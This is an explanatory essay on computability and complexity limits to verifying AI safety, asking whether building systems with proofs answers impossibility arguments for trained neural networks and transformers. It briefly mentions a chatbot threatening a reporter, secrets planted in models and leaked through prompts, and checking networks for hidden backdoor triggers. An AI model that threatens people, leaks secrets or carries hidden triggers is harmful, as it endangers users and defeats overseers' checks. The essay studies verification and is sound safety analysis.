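# Does "engineers build provable systems" answer AI impossibility proofs when the system is a trained neural network?

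## What is the construction reply, and which arguments does it answer?

Several researchers have used computability theory, the study of which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer, to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable AI system. They start from the result that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, however it was made, whether that program is safe. The usual answer, the construction reply, is that engineers don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can build a system together with a proof that it has the property they want, so they never have to discover that property afterwards. This practice is called verification by construction. The reply was developed for software that people write line by line, but most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which people write only in part. An automatic process called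 training fills in the rest.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can take any program and its input and always answer correctly whether the program will halt, meaning finish its work and stop. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers every property that is semantic, meaning that it concerns what the program computes and not how its text looks, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. "Its output never exceeds 1" is such a property, but "it is under a hundred lines long" concerns only the text and can be checked by counting the lines. The textbook form of the theorem concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs, but *No finite rulebook can certify every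 safe program* (2026) extends a close relative of it to other observable behaviour, such as the operations a program performs along the way.

Safety inherits the trouble from halting by a short argument. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, laid it out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) with a program that has only two steps. In slightly changed form it looks like this:

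```
def wrapper(x):
    unknown(x)     # any program whatever
    unsafe()       # reached only if unknown(x) finishes
```

Suppose a perfect safety checker could read any program's code and always determine correctly whether the program will ever execute `unsafe()`. We could then put any program in place of `unknown` and give the wrapper to the checker, without running either. If the checker returns "yes, unsafe", `unknown` must finish, because the wrapper reaches its second line only after `unknown` finishes. If the checker returns "no", `unknown` runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no such checker exists.

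*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this construction to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. It defines containing such an agent as stopping its program R on input D whenever running it would harm humans, and allowing it otherwise. That requires a function Harm(R, D) that always gives the right verdict. The paper then defines a program that runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and afterwards executes an explicitly harmful operation. As above, a correct verdict on this program would reveal whether T halts on I, which no program can decide in general. T itself must do no harm, because otherwise a "yes" from Harm would not show that T halts, so the paper treats T as isolated from the outside world.

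So far the theorem covers the whole class of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one program. Alfonseca and colleagues bridged this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, meaning it can run any program it receives as data, and that its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They also anticipated the construction reply and rejected it. They granted that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a requirement, succeeds in applications such as train scheduling, but only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence would run on a Turing-complete language (one that can express any program), carry powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. In their view, a narrower system could not do useful work on epidemics or climate change.

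The argument about Turing-complete languages is weak. CSER's counterexample, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, would be just as predictable if it were written in one. The ability to run any program doesn't settle much by itself either, since the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on it being harmless to run an arbitrary program T while T stays isolated. The problem arises when a system's harmful actions depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations, and whether they do depends on the system's design. It may still be true that no restricted design could be useful enough, but that is a claim about engineering, and computability theory does not prove it.

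### What the theorems rule out

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do on which inputs. It can cover only part of the system's behaviour, as "the output is never above 1" does. A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and either approves the system or does not. The verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

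Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a verifier that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs, but they allow a sound one that sometimes gives up. Tools that prove halting work this way. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, requires every answer to be correct but permits the answer "unknown". Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that in practice the best case is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That no longer follows when "unknown" is allowed, at least for the errors that matter most, because a sound verifier makes no false approvals, though it turns away some safe systems.

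In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a renewed argument for impossibility, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) describes the same choice, arguing that a verifier working within any sufficiently rich formal system will either miss genuine guarantees or issue false certificates. The first failure is much less serious for a builder who can change the design until the verifier approves it, since little is lost if the verifier misses some other safe design.

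### Two versions of the reply

CSER accepted the theorem but denied that it bears on the task. It argued that nobody needs a procedure for all programs, because people study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has been proved. Engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, and formal verification has had large successes, such as proofs that an operating system is correctly implemented. Programmers can also write code that is more transparent and easier to prove things about. In response to the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, CSER said that engineers could design an AI not to do so, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary anyway. CSER acknowledged that a program may be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in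 practice, and considered this a great potential source of risk.

CSER appealed to what engineers already do, while *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gave a recipe for building provable systems. An expanded version appeared as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The argument starts with a new proof of the impossibility. Let a judge be a function that accepts or rejects each output of an AI model, given the input, and suppose a verifier could always tell whether a model satisfies the judge on every input. Then somebody could build an unusual model that contains the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and does the opposite of the verdict. The model produces a bad output on some input if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier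 is wrong either way.

Melo and colleagues concluded from this that people should stop trying to align arbitrary models and build aligned ones instead. Their construction starts with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system assembled from these in finitely many steps also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and the record of how each one was assembled proves that it has the property.

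A small case shows the mechanics. Take the property "for every input, the output lies between 0 and 1", which one would want of a model that scores how probably an image shows a cat. Define clip(z) as z itself when z lies between 0 and 1, as 0 when z is lower, and as 1 when z is higher. Three rules are then easy to prove:

- If f always finishes and returns a number, clip(f(x)) has the property, whatever f may be.
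- If f and g have the property, so does their product f(x) · g(x).
- If f and g have the property, so does their average.

Plain addition is not on the list because it can leave the guaranteed range, as in 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A builder who wants to add must clip the sum, here to 1. Each step that follows these rules keeps its output in the range, so a system of four hundred pieces needs no new proof at the end.

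One program outside the set takes a whole number n and checks every even number from 4 up to n. It returns 2 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, and 0.5 otherwise. The program always halts, and it has the property exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. Proving that the finished program has the property therefore requires proving the conjecture, but an engineer who is still building it can guarantee the property by wrapping the output in clip.

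The example also shows that a guarantee of this kind may establish very little, since a clipped score always lies between 0 and 1 but can still be wrong about every cat. Melo and colleagues noted that the same technique can produce a provably *misaligned* model, and that the hard part in practice is defining the judge. They extend the method by proposing a filter on outputs and a requirement that every system halt. The article restates established theorems and reports no experiment, so it shows that a set of proved systems exists but not that any of them is capable.

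Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate of this sort covers one fixed system at one moment. He grants that such a certificate is possible, but argues that a truly general system would rewrite its own code, and that no algorithm can tell, across all systems and all ways of rewriting, whether the next version keeps the property. A defender of the composition argument can answer that a designer can permit only modifications that provably preserve the property. Gumbau Mezquita would call the resulting system narrow because it has given up open-ended change, and he counts such restrictions as structural sacrifices. The disagreement is then about how much ability the system loses under the restriction, which no theorem on either side measures.

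Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for provable AI safety, proposes a variant of this reply that doesn't require proving anything about a network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests that people use powerful neural networks to learn new algorithms, extract those algorithms into formally verified software, and deploy only the software. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted this way grows with intelligence.

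### Program and proof together

The idea is half a century older than the dispute about AI. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra derived an algorithm from its specification, whereas others took both as given and tried to prove that the algorithm met the specification. In his example, one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out, and the second must never try to take an item from an empty buffer. Dijkstra let n be the number of items, so the requirement became n ≥ 0. Adding an item cannot break it, because n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 ≥ 0. Removing one is safe only when n ≥ 1. The proof therefore needs n ≥ 1 before each removal, so he wrote the program to wait for it. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he looked for a subclass of programs that people can understand and justify,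 and gave up looking for methods that work on "arbitrary, given programs". The construction reply makes the same move. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, he urged programmers to let proof and program "grow hand in hand". In *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*, he claimed convincing and practical methods for a great number of small programs.

The opposite practice is post-hoc verification, the attempt to prove a property of a finished system whose makers had no proof in mind. Robert Floyd published a method for it in 1967. The verifier attaches assertions about the variables to points in the program and proves that each stretch of code leads from one true assertion to the next. Van Emden (2018), in *Correct by construction*, found this daunting even for a famous short routine, the partitioning step in Tony Hoare's 1961 sorting algorithm. In 1968 van Emden had accepted a sorting program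 as correct after it sorted one array of thirty-six elements, the longest that fitted on a line of printer paper. Dijkstra distrusted such checks because people who treat a mechanism as a black box can only test it, and testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and one more fixed number, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the sum. The most common textbook choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. With inputs 3 and 1, multipliers 2 and −4, and an added 1, the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and the ReLU returns 3. If the second multiplier were −8, the sum would be −1 and the ReLU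 would return 0.

The multipliers and added numbers are the network's weights. The architecture is the arrangement of layers, operations and loops that uses them. A network with two inputs, one layer of three units and one output unit has thirteen weights, and changing their values usually changes the network's behaviour but not its architecture. Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which represents a text as a sequence of short pieces, each encoded as a list of numbers. It alternates between two kinds of step. One mixes information between positions in the text, in proportions calculated from the text itself. The other passes each position through a small network like the one above. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next piece. Such models have billions of weights or more.

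Developers set these numbers through training, not by hand. They choose examples and an error score that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones, then run gradient descent. For each weight, gradient descent works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the score and η is the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight and computes w · x, with one example where x = 2 and the wanted output is 6, and the score is the squared difference. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the score is 16. The slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the score to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92. Further steps bring w closer to 3, although nobody wrote an instruction to multiply by three.

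Real training repeats such steps many times over all the weights at once and ends with a list of numbers and a score on examples. The steps come with no assertion like Dijkstra's n ≥ 0 unless somebody adds one, and a low score is evidence about the inputs used to compute it.

Melo and colleagues nevertheless expect the construction reply to carry over to trained networks. They argue that if developers design architectures with provable properties, training will preserve those properties. Clipping is a small example that supports them, since a network that ends in a clip keeps its outputs between 0 and 1 whatever its weights are. But training sets the weights, so how far the reply extends depends on how much of what people want to prove about a network follows from the architecture they chose.

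## Which step of the reply does training put in doubt?

Written out as an argument, the construction reply has three premises:

1. The theorems of Turing and Rice rule out a procedure that judges every program correctly. They do not show that any particular program is impossible to prove safe.
2. Builders need a guarantee for one program only, and they choose that program.
3. They choose it together with a proof that it has the property they want.

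If all three hold, the theorems do not stop builders from having a system with a guarantee.

Premises 1 and 2 aren't sufficient without the proof, because some individual programs have a property that nobody can prove from a given set of axioms. Suppose a formal system had only true theorems and proofs that a computer could check, and it contained a proof for every program that runs forever. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running a program while listing all the system's proofs. Either the program would stop, or the proof that it never stops would turn up. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for all programs, so every such system lacks a proof for some programs that run forever. Builders who picked one of these would have a specific program but no guarantee. Choosing a program helps only if the choice depends on the proof, as it did when Dijkstra made his program wait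 because the proof needed an item in the buffer.

### What training changes

Training doesn't put Premise 1 in doubt, because it is a mathematical statement that doesn't depend on how anyone made the program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, however opaque, so a trained network can have interesting provable properties even though it is an uninterpreted list of numbers. For example, the one-weight network from the previous section, which training had taken to 2.92 · x, is as uninterpreted as any other, but it is easy to prove that it returns a positive number for every positive input.

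A better version of the objection is that a company trains many networks and can't know in advance which weights will come out, so it needs a method that works for whatever training returns. This seems to bring back the "every" in the impossibility proofs. But "every network this training process could return" is a much narrower class than "every program", and an impossibility result for a wide class doesn't necessarily hold for a narrower one. The systems that Melo and colleagues assemble from proved parts also form an infinite class, and the assembly rules determine the verdict for all of them. The company can also discard any network its verifier can't decide and train another. If the verifier can't decide nearly all of them, the company has nothing to deploy, but that is a practical failure that the theorems don't predict.

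Premise 2, that builders choose the program, holds in part for a trained network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but they can't predict the exact mechanisms that emerge from training, and people understand those mechanisms poorly.

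Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, hold the same view of how AI is made. The second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* describe AIs as code that runs on computers but doesn't resemble handcrafted software. Soares explained the difference in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, its programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, there is no line setting "threaten reporters" to true that they can change to false. He said that people wrote and understand the process that tunes the numbers, but the AI is the tuned numbers themselves.

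So people choose a family of programs, and training selects one program from it. In the small network, people decide that there will be thirteen weights and what each one multiplies or adds to, and training sets their values. Choosing the family can still be very useful, because anything true of every program in the family is true of the one that training finds.

Ordinary training does not supply the proof in premise 3, because no step of it involves finding a reason why the network should do well on inputs outside the training data. The one-weight network was trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give 6. Its makers could have wanted a program that multiplies by three or one that adds 4, and training on that example would have produced the same weight and the same nearly perfect score. On the input 5 the network returns 14.6, which is close to the 15 they would want from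 multiplying by three but far from the 9 they would want from adding 4.

### Understanding a system and proving things about it

People who call AI systems "grown" are mostly worried that nobody can explain them. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts these systems with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would affect the program's behaviour.

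Gaining even a little such knowledge about a trained model takes ingenuity. The same page describes how Transluce, a research lab, asked a fairly small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. The researchers looked at which internal values had been unusually high and found that some of the strongest were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those values, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The researchers also explained only one error, which does not prove that the model compares other pairs of numbers correctly.

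The construction reply, however, needs a proof, and people can understand a system well without one. Deep Blue's engineers knew what their numbers meant but had no proof that the program would win, and it lost the first game of the 1997 match. A commenter on *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* puts bridges, planes and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) among engineered things whose behavior people can readily explain, and plant varieties, most drugs and trained models among those whose behavior they can't. But nobody has proved the whole Linux kernel correct, and its developers regularly fix bugs in it. Conversely, a program that nobody designed can come with a proof.

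### Searching for programs with and without proof

A superoptimiser takes a short sequence of processor instructions and searches for a faster or smaller one that does the same job. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken built one called STOKE, whose search is a lot like training. It starts from a random sequence of instructions. At each step it makes a random change, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two, and runs the result on a set of test inputs, 32 by default. The error score is roughly the number of output bits that differ from the original program's output. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. Gradient descent also changes a program in small steps to reduce an error on examples, though it chooses the steps by calculating slopes.

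The two differ once the score reaches zero. STOKE then passes the candidate to a validator, which turns both programs into logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state would make their results differ. If none would, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the prover returns such a state and STOKE adds it to the tests. Schkufza and colleagues would have liked to validate every candidate, but the validator could run well under a hundred checks a second, compared with almost 500,000 test runs.

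STOKE produced a version of a routine that the cryptography library OpenSSL uses to multiply very large numbers. It was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's version at full optimisation, and slightly faster than experts' handwritten code. It also used a different method from the compiler's code, one that no series of small, meaning-preserving changes would have reached. Nobody designed this program, yet it came with a proof of equivalence, although the proof rests on simplifying assumptions, for instance about how the code addresses memory.

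The same work shows why a low error score can't replace the last step. For example, a program might be meant to round a number up to the next power of two, so that 5 gives 8. A power of two has exactly one 1 among its binary digits (8 is 1000), so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong per test and scores almost perfectly without computing anything.

Henry Massalin's original 1987 superoptimiser stopped before that last step. It tried instruction sequences from shortest to longest and kept the first that agreed with the original program on a set of test cases. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) describes this check as fast and probabilistic. Massalin's search was more systematic than STOKE's but gave a weaker guarantee.

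Other tools let the proof steer the search. Souper, which Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) describe in *Souper*, uses a method called counterexample-guided synthesis. One of their examples is a function that computes 3z + z under one condition and 2z + 2z otherwise. A simplified run could go as follows:

- The solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold, looks for a short program that gives the right answer on at least one input. It proposes z + 3, which is right for z = 1.
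- Souper asks the solver for any input on which the proposal is wrong. It finds z = 2, where the answer should be 8 and the proposal gives 5.
- Souper rules out that proposal and starts again. The solver now proposes shifting z two binary places to the left, which multiplies it by 4.
- Souper asks again for an input on which the proposal is wrong. None exists, so the two programs are equivalent and Souper accepts the replacement.

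When Sasnauskas and colleagues ran Souper on the source code of LLVM, a large compiler project, it found about 7,900 distinct improvements and applied them 85,000 times. Souper can also check improvements proposed by untrusted sources, because the check doesn't depend on where a proposal came from. For the same reason, a trained model can take part in the search. *PrediPrune* (2025) uses machine learning to discard unpromising candidates before they reach Souper's solver, which still has to validate each one that remains. If the model discards a good candidate, Souper misses an improvement, but the model can't make Souper accept a wrong one.

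The closest parallel to a neural network is sketching, which Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues describe in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*. The programmer writes a program with gaps in it and a separate specification, and an automatic search fills the gaps so that the whole program meets the specification. In *Program sketching* (2012), Solar-Lezama says that the programmer supplies the strategy and the machine works out the low-level details. An architecture is a strategy in much the same sense, and its weights are the gaps. Yet *Sketching with Partial Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, calls the finished program "correct by construction", although no person wrote the parts that fill the gaps. Suppose the gap is w in w · x, and the specification requires the output to equal x + x + x for every whole number x from 0 to 1,000. The search returns w = 3 and a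 proof that the program meets the specification. Gradient descent, with its single example, had reached w = 2.92 and a score of about 0.03.

A blind search can satisfy premise 3 as well as a derivation by hand like Dijkstra's, provided the search returns a program only when it also returns a proof. The relevant distinction is therefore whether a program comes with a proof, not whether it was "grown" or "built". By that test, Massalin's output belongs with ordinary trained networks, and STOKE's belongs with Dijkstra's buffer.

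The superoptimisers had two advantages that a large language model lacks. The original program served as an exact specification, so nobody had to write one, and the programs they optimised were short and free of loops. Sasnauskas and colleagues judged in 2017 that solvers could handle equivalence proofs over tens to hundreds of instructions, while a large model has billions of weights. The superoptimisers therefore show that search and proof are compatible, but not that proof is practical at that size.

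### Does a missing proof mean that no proof exists?

Anyone who takes the construction reply seriously can use it to argue against present-day AI. On this view, the reply works because design, implementation and verification develop together. Software engineers have long known that writing code without much care and then trying to prove it correct goes badly. A huge network is the extreme case, because training does not enforce correctness on inputs outside its data. On this view, people who want guarantees should therefore stop training opaque networks and build systems they understand from the start. The argument's strength is that it consistently applies to AI developers the condition under which the reply is valid.

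However, this argument does not fully support its conclusion. If the network comes without a proof, the construction reply gives no assurance about it, but someone may still be able to find a proof later. The experience of software engineers is good evidence that finding one will take a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible, particularly for modest properties such as a limit on the size of the output.

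A verifier that may return "unknown" might do so mostly on contrived programs, like the one whose output depends on Goldbach's conjecture. Engineers don't write such programs, but they don't write a trained network's weights either. Defenders of trained networks can reply that a network repeats a few simple operations in a regular pattern, which a verifier could exploit. That pattern comes from the architecture, though, and two networks with the same architecture can behave completely differently. The defence therefore depends on the weights themselves having regularity of a kind that shortens proofs, and whether gradient descent produces it is a question for experiments.

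### What a proof could be about

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the system" as one thing. A proof could be about the architecture, the training procedure or the finished weights, and the same claim can be false of one and true of another. An example is the claim that the earlier network, w · x, keeps its output between −3 and 3 for every input between −1 and 1.

The claim is false of the architecture, because the architecture allows w to be 10. A designer who wants the architecture to guarantee the claim has to change the plan, for example by clipping the output to that range, and can then finish the proof before training begins. All three premises hold for a property proved this way, whatever training does.

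The claim is true of the training procedure, given the previous section's example and step size. The score is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8(w − 3). With a step size of 0.1, each step moves w by −0.8(w − 3), which closes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3. Training starts at w = 1, so w climbs towards 3 and never passes it, however many steps follow. This proof doesn't require inspecting the final weight, but it does depend on the step size. With a step size of 0.2, the first step takes w from 1 to 4.2, and the claim fails.

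Real training involves billions of weights, which affect one another's slopes, and data that no formula describes. Developers understand every step, as Soares says, but that doesn't give them a theorem about the result of all the steps. An easier way to get a theorem about the procedure is to copy STOKE and put a sound verifier at the end, so that the procedure returns only networks that pass. Every network it returns then has the property, whatever happened during training. But the procedure may return nothing. Certified training tries to reduce that risk by making the verifier's calculation part of the error score.

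The claim is also true of the finished weights. Once somebody reads off w = 2.92, the proof takes one line, since an input of size at most 1 gives an output of size at most 2.92. This is post-hoc verification, and it is easy here only because there is a single weight to read. The construction reply doesn't show that it stays easy with more weights, since the reply concerns builders who already have their proof when they choose the program.

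## Does undecidability apply to a trained network at all?

For many networks, a verifier can settle any exactly specified question by running the network on every input it could ever receive. This doesn't require understanding the weights, and nobody can read billions of them as easily as the single one in 2.92 · x.

### Running every input

A network that reads greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 784 × 8 = 6,272 input bits and therefore 2^6272 possible inputs. It performs the same fixed number of additions, multiplications and activations on each image, so it always finishes. A verifier can check the output for every image against the specification and approve the network if it finds no violation. This verifier always finishes and is both sound and complete. Turing and Rice showed that no verifier can do all this for every program, but their proofs rely on programs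 that may run forever, and networks of this kind always finish. Melo and colleagues make the same point about any network with an L-bit input, and so 2^L possible inputs. This includes recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in, provided the number of rounds is fixed.

This method works equally well however the weights were set, whether by gradient descent or by somebody choosing them by hand to deceive the verifier. A program written by a person can still be hard to check, as the Goldbach program from the first section shows. If that program's input were limited to 64 bits, we could settle whether its output stays in range by running it on every input.

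Testing all 2^6272 images would take more than 10^1862 years, even at a billion billion images per second. Melo and colleagues don't regard this as a practical solution. Every question about a real computer is decidable in theory because its memory is limited, but they want a limit on the scale of 2^80 steps, not 2^1,000,000.

Running every input is practical when there are few of them. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts per secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tried only 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would on average have missed every leak in 41% of those combinations. Even with the complete check, running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time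 changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, so a proof by enumeration covers only the computation the verifier ran, which may differ slightly from the one users get.

### Why no fast method is known

A verifier need not try every input. Each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or returns 0. Once we fix the pattern of which units do which, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether that function ever breaks a linear requirement, such as "the output stays below 5". This works even if the inputs are real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. But a network with k units can have up to 2^k patterns, and a verifier may have to check a great many of them.

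Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that searching for a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if checking a proposed solution is quick, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems.

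The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives an explicit construction for formulas like this one:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c)

The question is whether some choice of true and false for a, b and c makes both brackets true. The network has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Four ReLU units per variable calculate one value that is 1 when the variable is true and another that is 1 when it is false. Two more units per bracket add up the three relevant values and limit the sum to 1. The output adds up these limited sums. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, both brackets are true and the output is 2. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, only the second is true, so the output is 1. Wurm also proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the true-or-false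 choice they round to.

The output therefore reaches the number of brackets only if the formula has a solution. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 brackets, the network needs 3,201 units besides the inputs, which is tiny by current standards. A verifier that could quickly decide, for any such network, whether the output always stays below 1,000 could also quickly decide whether the corresponding formula has a solution.

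A single run is enough to confirm that an input causes a violation, but there may be no comparably short evidence that every input is fine. Proving that no violation exists is a co-NP-complete problem. Feng and Stiller point out that no method of proof can therefore provide a short, quickly checkable proof for every language model that never leaks, unless NP and co-NP turn out to be the same class, which few experts expect. Models without a short proof resemble the programs in the previous section that run forever although no proof shows it, except that these models do have proofs, which are too long to use. The builder's remedy is again to choose a network that comes with a short proof.

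Wurm's classification shows that the difficulty of verifying a network also depends on the property to be proved. Checking monotonicity, for instance that a higher income never lowers a credit score, is co-NP-complete, like the simpler checks. Checking for a backdoor is harder, because the verifier must determine whether some hidden trigger would force an attacker's chosen output when added to every input, and so must consider all inputs for each possible trigger. The problem becomes harder still if the weights are uncertain, for example because memory faults may alter them. This is true even for networks without nonlinear units, on which the usual checks are easy, because an unknown input times an unknown weight is not a linear expression. A proof that covers a range of possible weights can therefore be much harder to find than a proof about one finished network.

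These are all worst-case results. They show that, assuming the usual conjectures, no fast method handles every network in a class, and their proofs use networks designed to be difficult. A trained network need not resemble those networks, though other proofs show that the difficulty remains when random noise is added to the weights.

### Texts without a length limit

Theorists who study transformers usually allow texts of any length, so there are infinitely many inputs to test. Much of their work concerns whether a given transformer, which returns 1 or 0 for each text, returns 1 for at least one text. Many verification problems have this form. For example, to prove that a spam filter always blocks messages with a certain link, a verifier must show that no message contains the link and still gets through.

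Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no procedure can determine, for every transformer encoder, whether some text makes it return 1. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and gives one verdict. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into an encoder that returns 1 for some text only if the puzzle has a solution. These encoders are idealised. They receive the exact number of each position, however long the text is, and their attention, the step that mixes information between positions, uses only the positions with the highest score. Ordinary models spread attention over all positions with a smooth formula called softmax.

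Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, obtained the same result for a much simpler and more realistic model, with two softmax layers and no information about word order. The attention can give every position the same weight, so that it only takes averages. They showed that such transformers can compare polynomials whose variables are word counts. For example, one could build a transformer that returns 1 only if the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's. It would return 1 for "aaabb", because 9 = 2 · 4 + 1. To tell whether such a transformer returns 1 for any text at all, a verifier must find out whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can do this for every polynomial equation. In their experiments, transformers learned some nonlinear counting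 rules of this type, so training can produce the relevant kind of behaviour.

Both proofs assume that the numbers inside the transformer can become more precise as the text gets longer, but ordinary hardware uses a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the question is decidable with fixed precision, roughly because attention can then distinguish only so much, however long the text is. But if the designer can choose any scheme for encoding positions, the question is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no quick method solves NEXPTIME-hard problems, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete problems rests on a conjecture.

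Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score. Deciding whether such a transformer ever returns 1, or whether two of them always agree, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, it takes doubly exponential time. This holds even if all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits. These transformers can check that a text correctly counts up to 2^(2^N), a number with 309 digits when N = 10, while their size grows only moderately with N. A small transformer may therefore return 1 only on texts too long for anyone to write down.

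Such a text would never reach a deployed system, because developers limit the length of what their systems read. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that with a length limit the question is decidable for every transformer whose output can be calculated. If running time is measured against the limit itself, the question is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Feng and Stiller found a matching result for proving that a model never leaks. This problem is co-NP-complete if prompts and answers are limited in length and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A small change in architecture can make an easy problem hard. Their algorithm certifies a yes-or-no answer in polynomial time, given exact arithmetic, if every layer but the last mixes information only between nearby words and a single attention step then averages over the whole text. With two layers that each attend to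 the whole text, the problem is co-NP-complete.

Text length and precision account for much of the variation in these results:

| Model | Inputs | Numbers inside the model | Difficulty of exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (Katz and colleagues) | fixed size | exact | NP-complete to find a violation |
| Language model with limited answers (Feng and Stiller) | limited length | limited precision | co-NP-complete to prove there is no leak |
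| Transformer encoder (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange) | any length | fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer attending to one position at a time (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | any length | fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two-layer softmax transformer (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues) | any length | precision grows with the text | undecidable |

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws the same distinction for deployed systems. It claims that no verifier can be sound, complete and quick, a limit Agarwal calls the "semantic barrier". For ordinary feedforward networks, this follows from NP-hardness. For architectures that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a sound and complete verifier at any speed. Deployed language models have finite precision and a fixed context window (the maximum length of text they can take in),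 so Agarwal concludes that NP-hardness applies to them and Rice's theorem does not.

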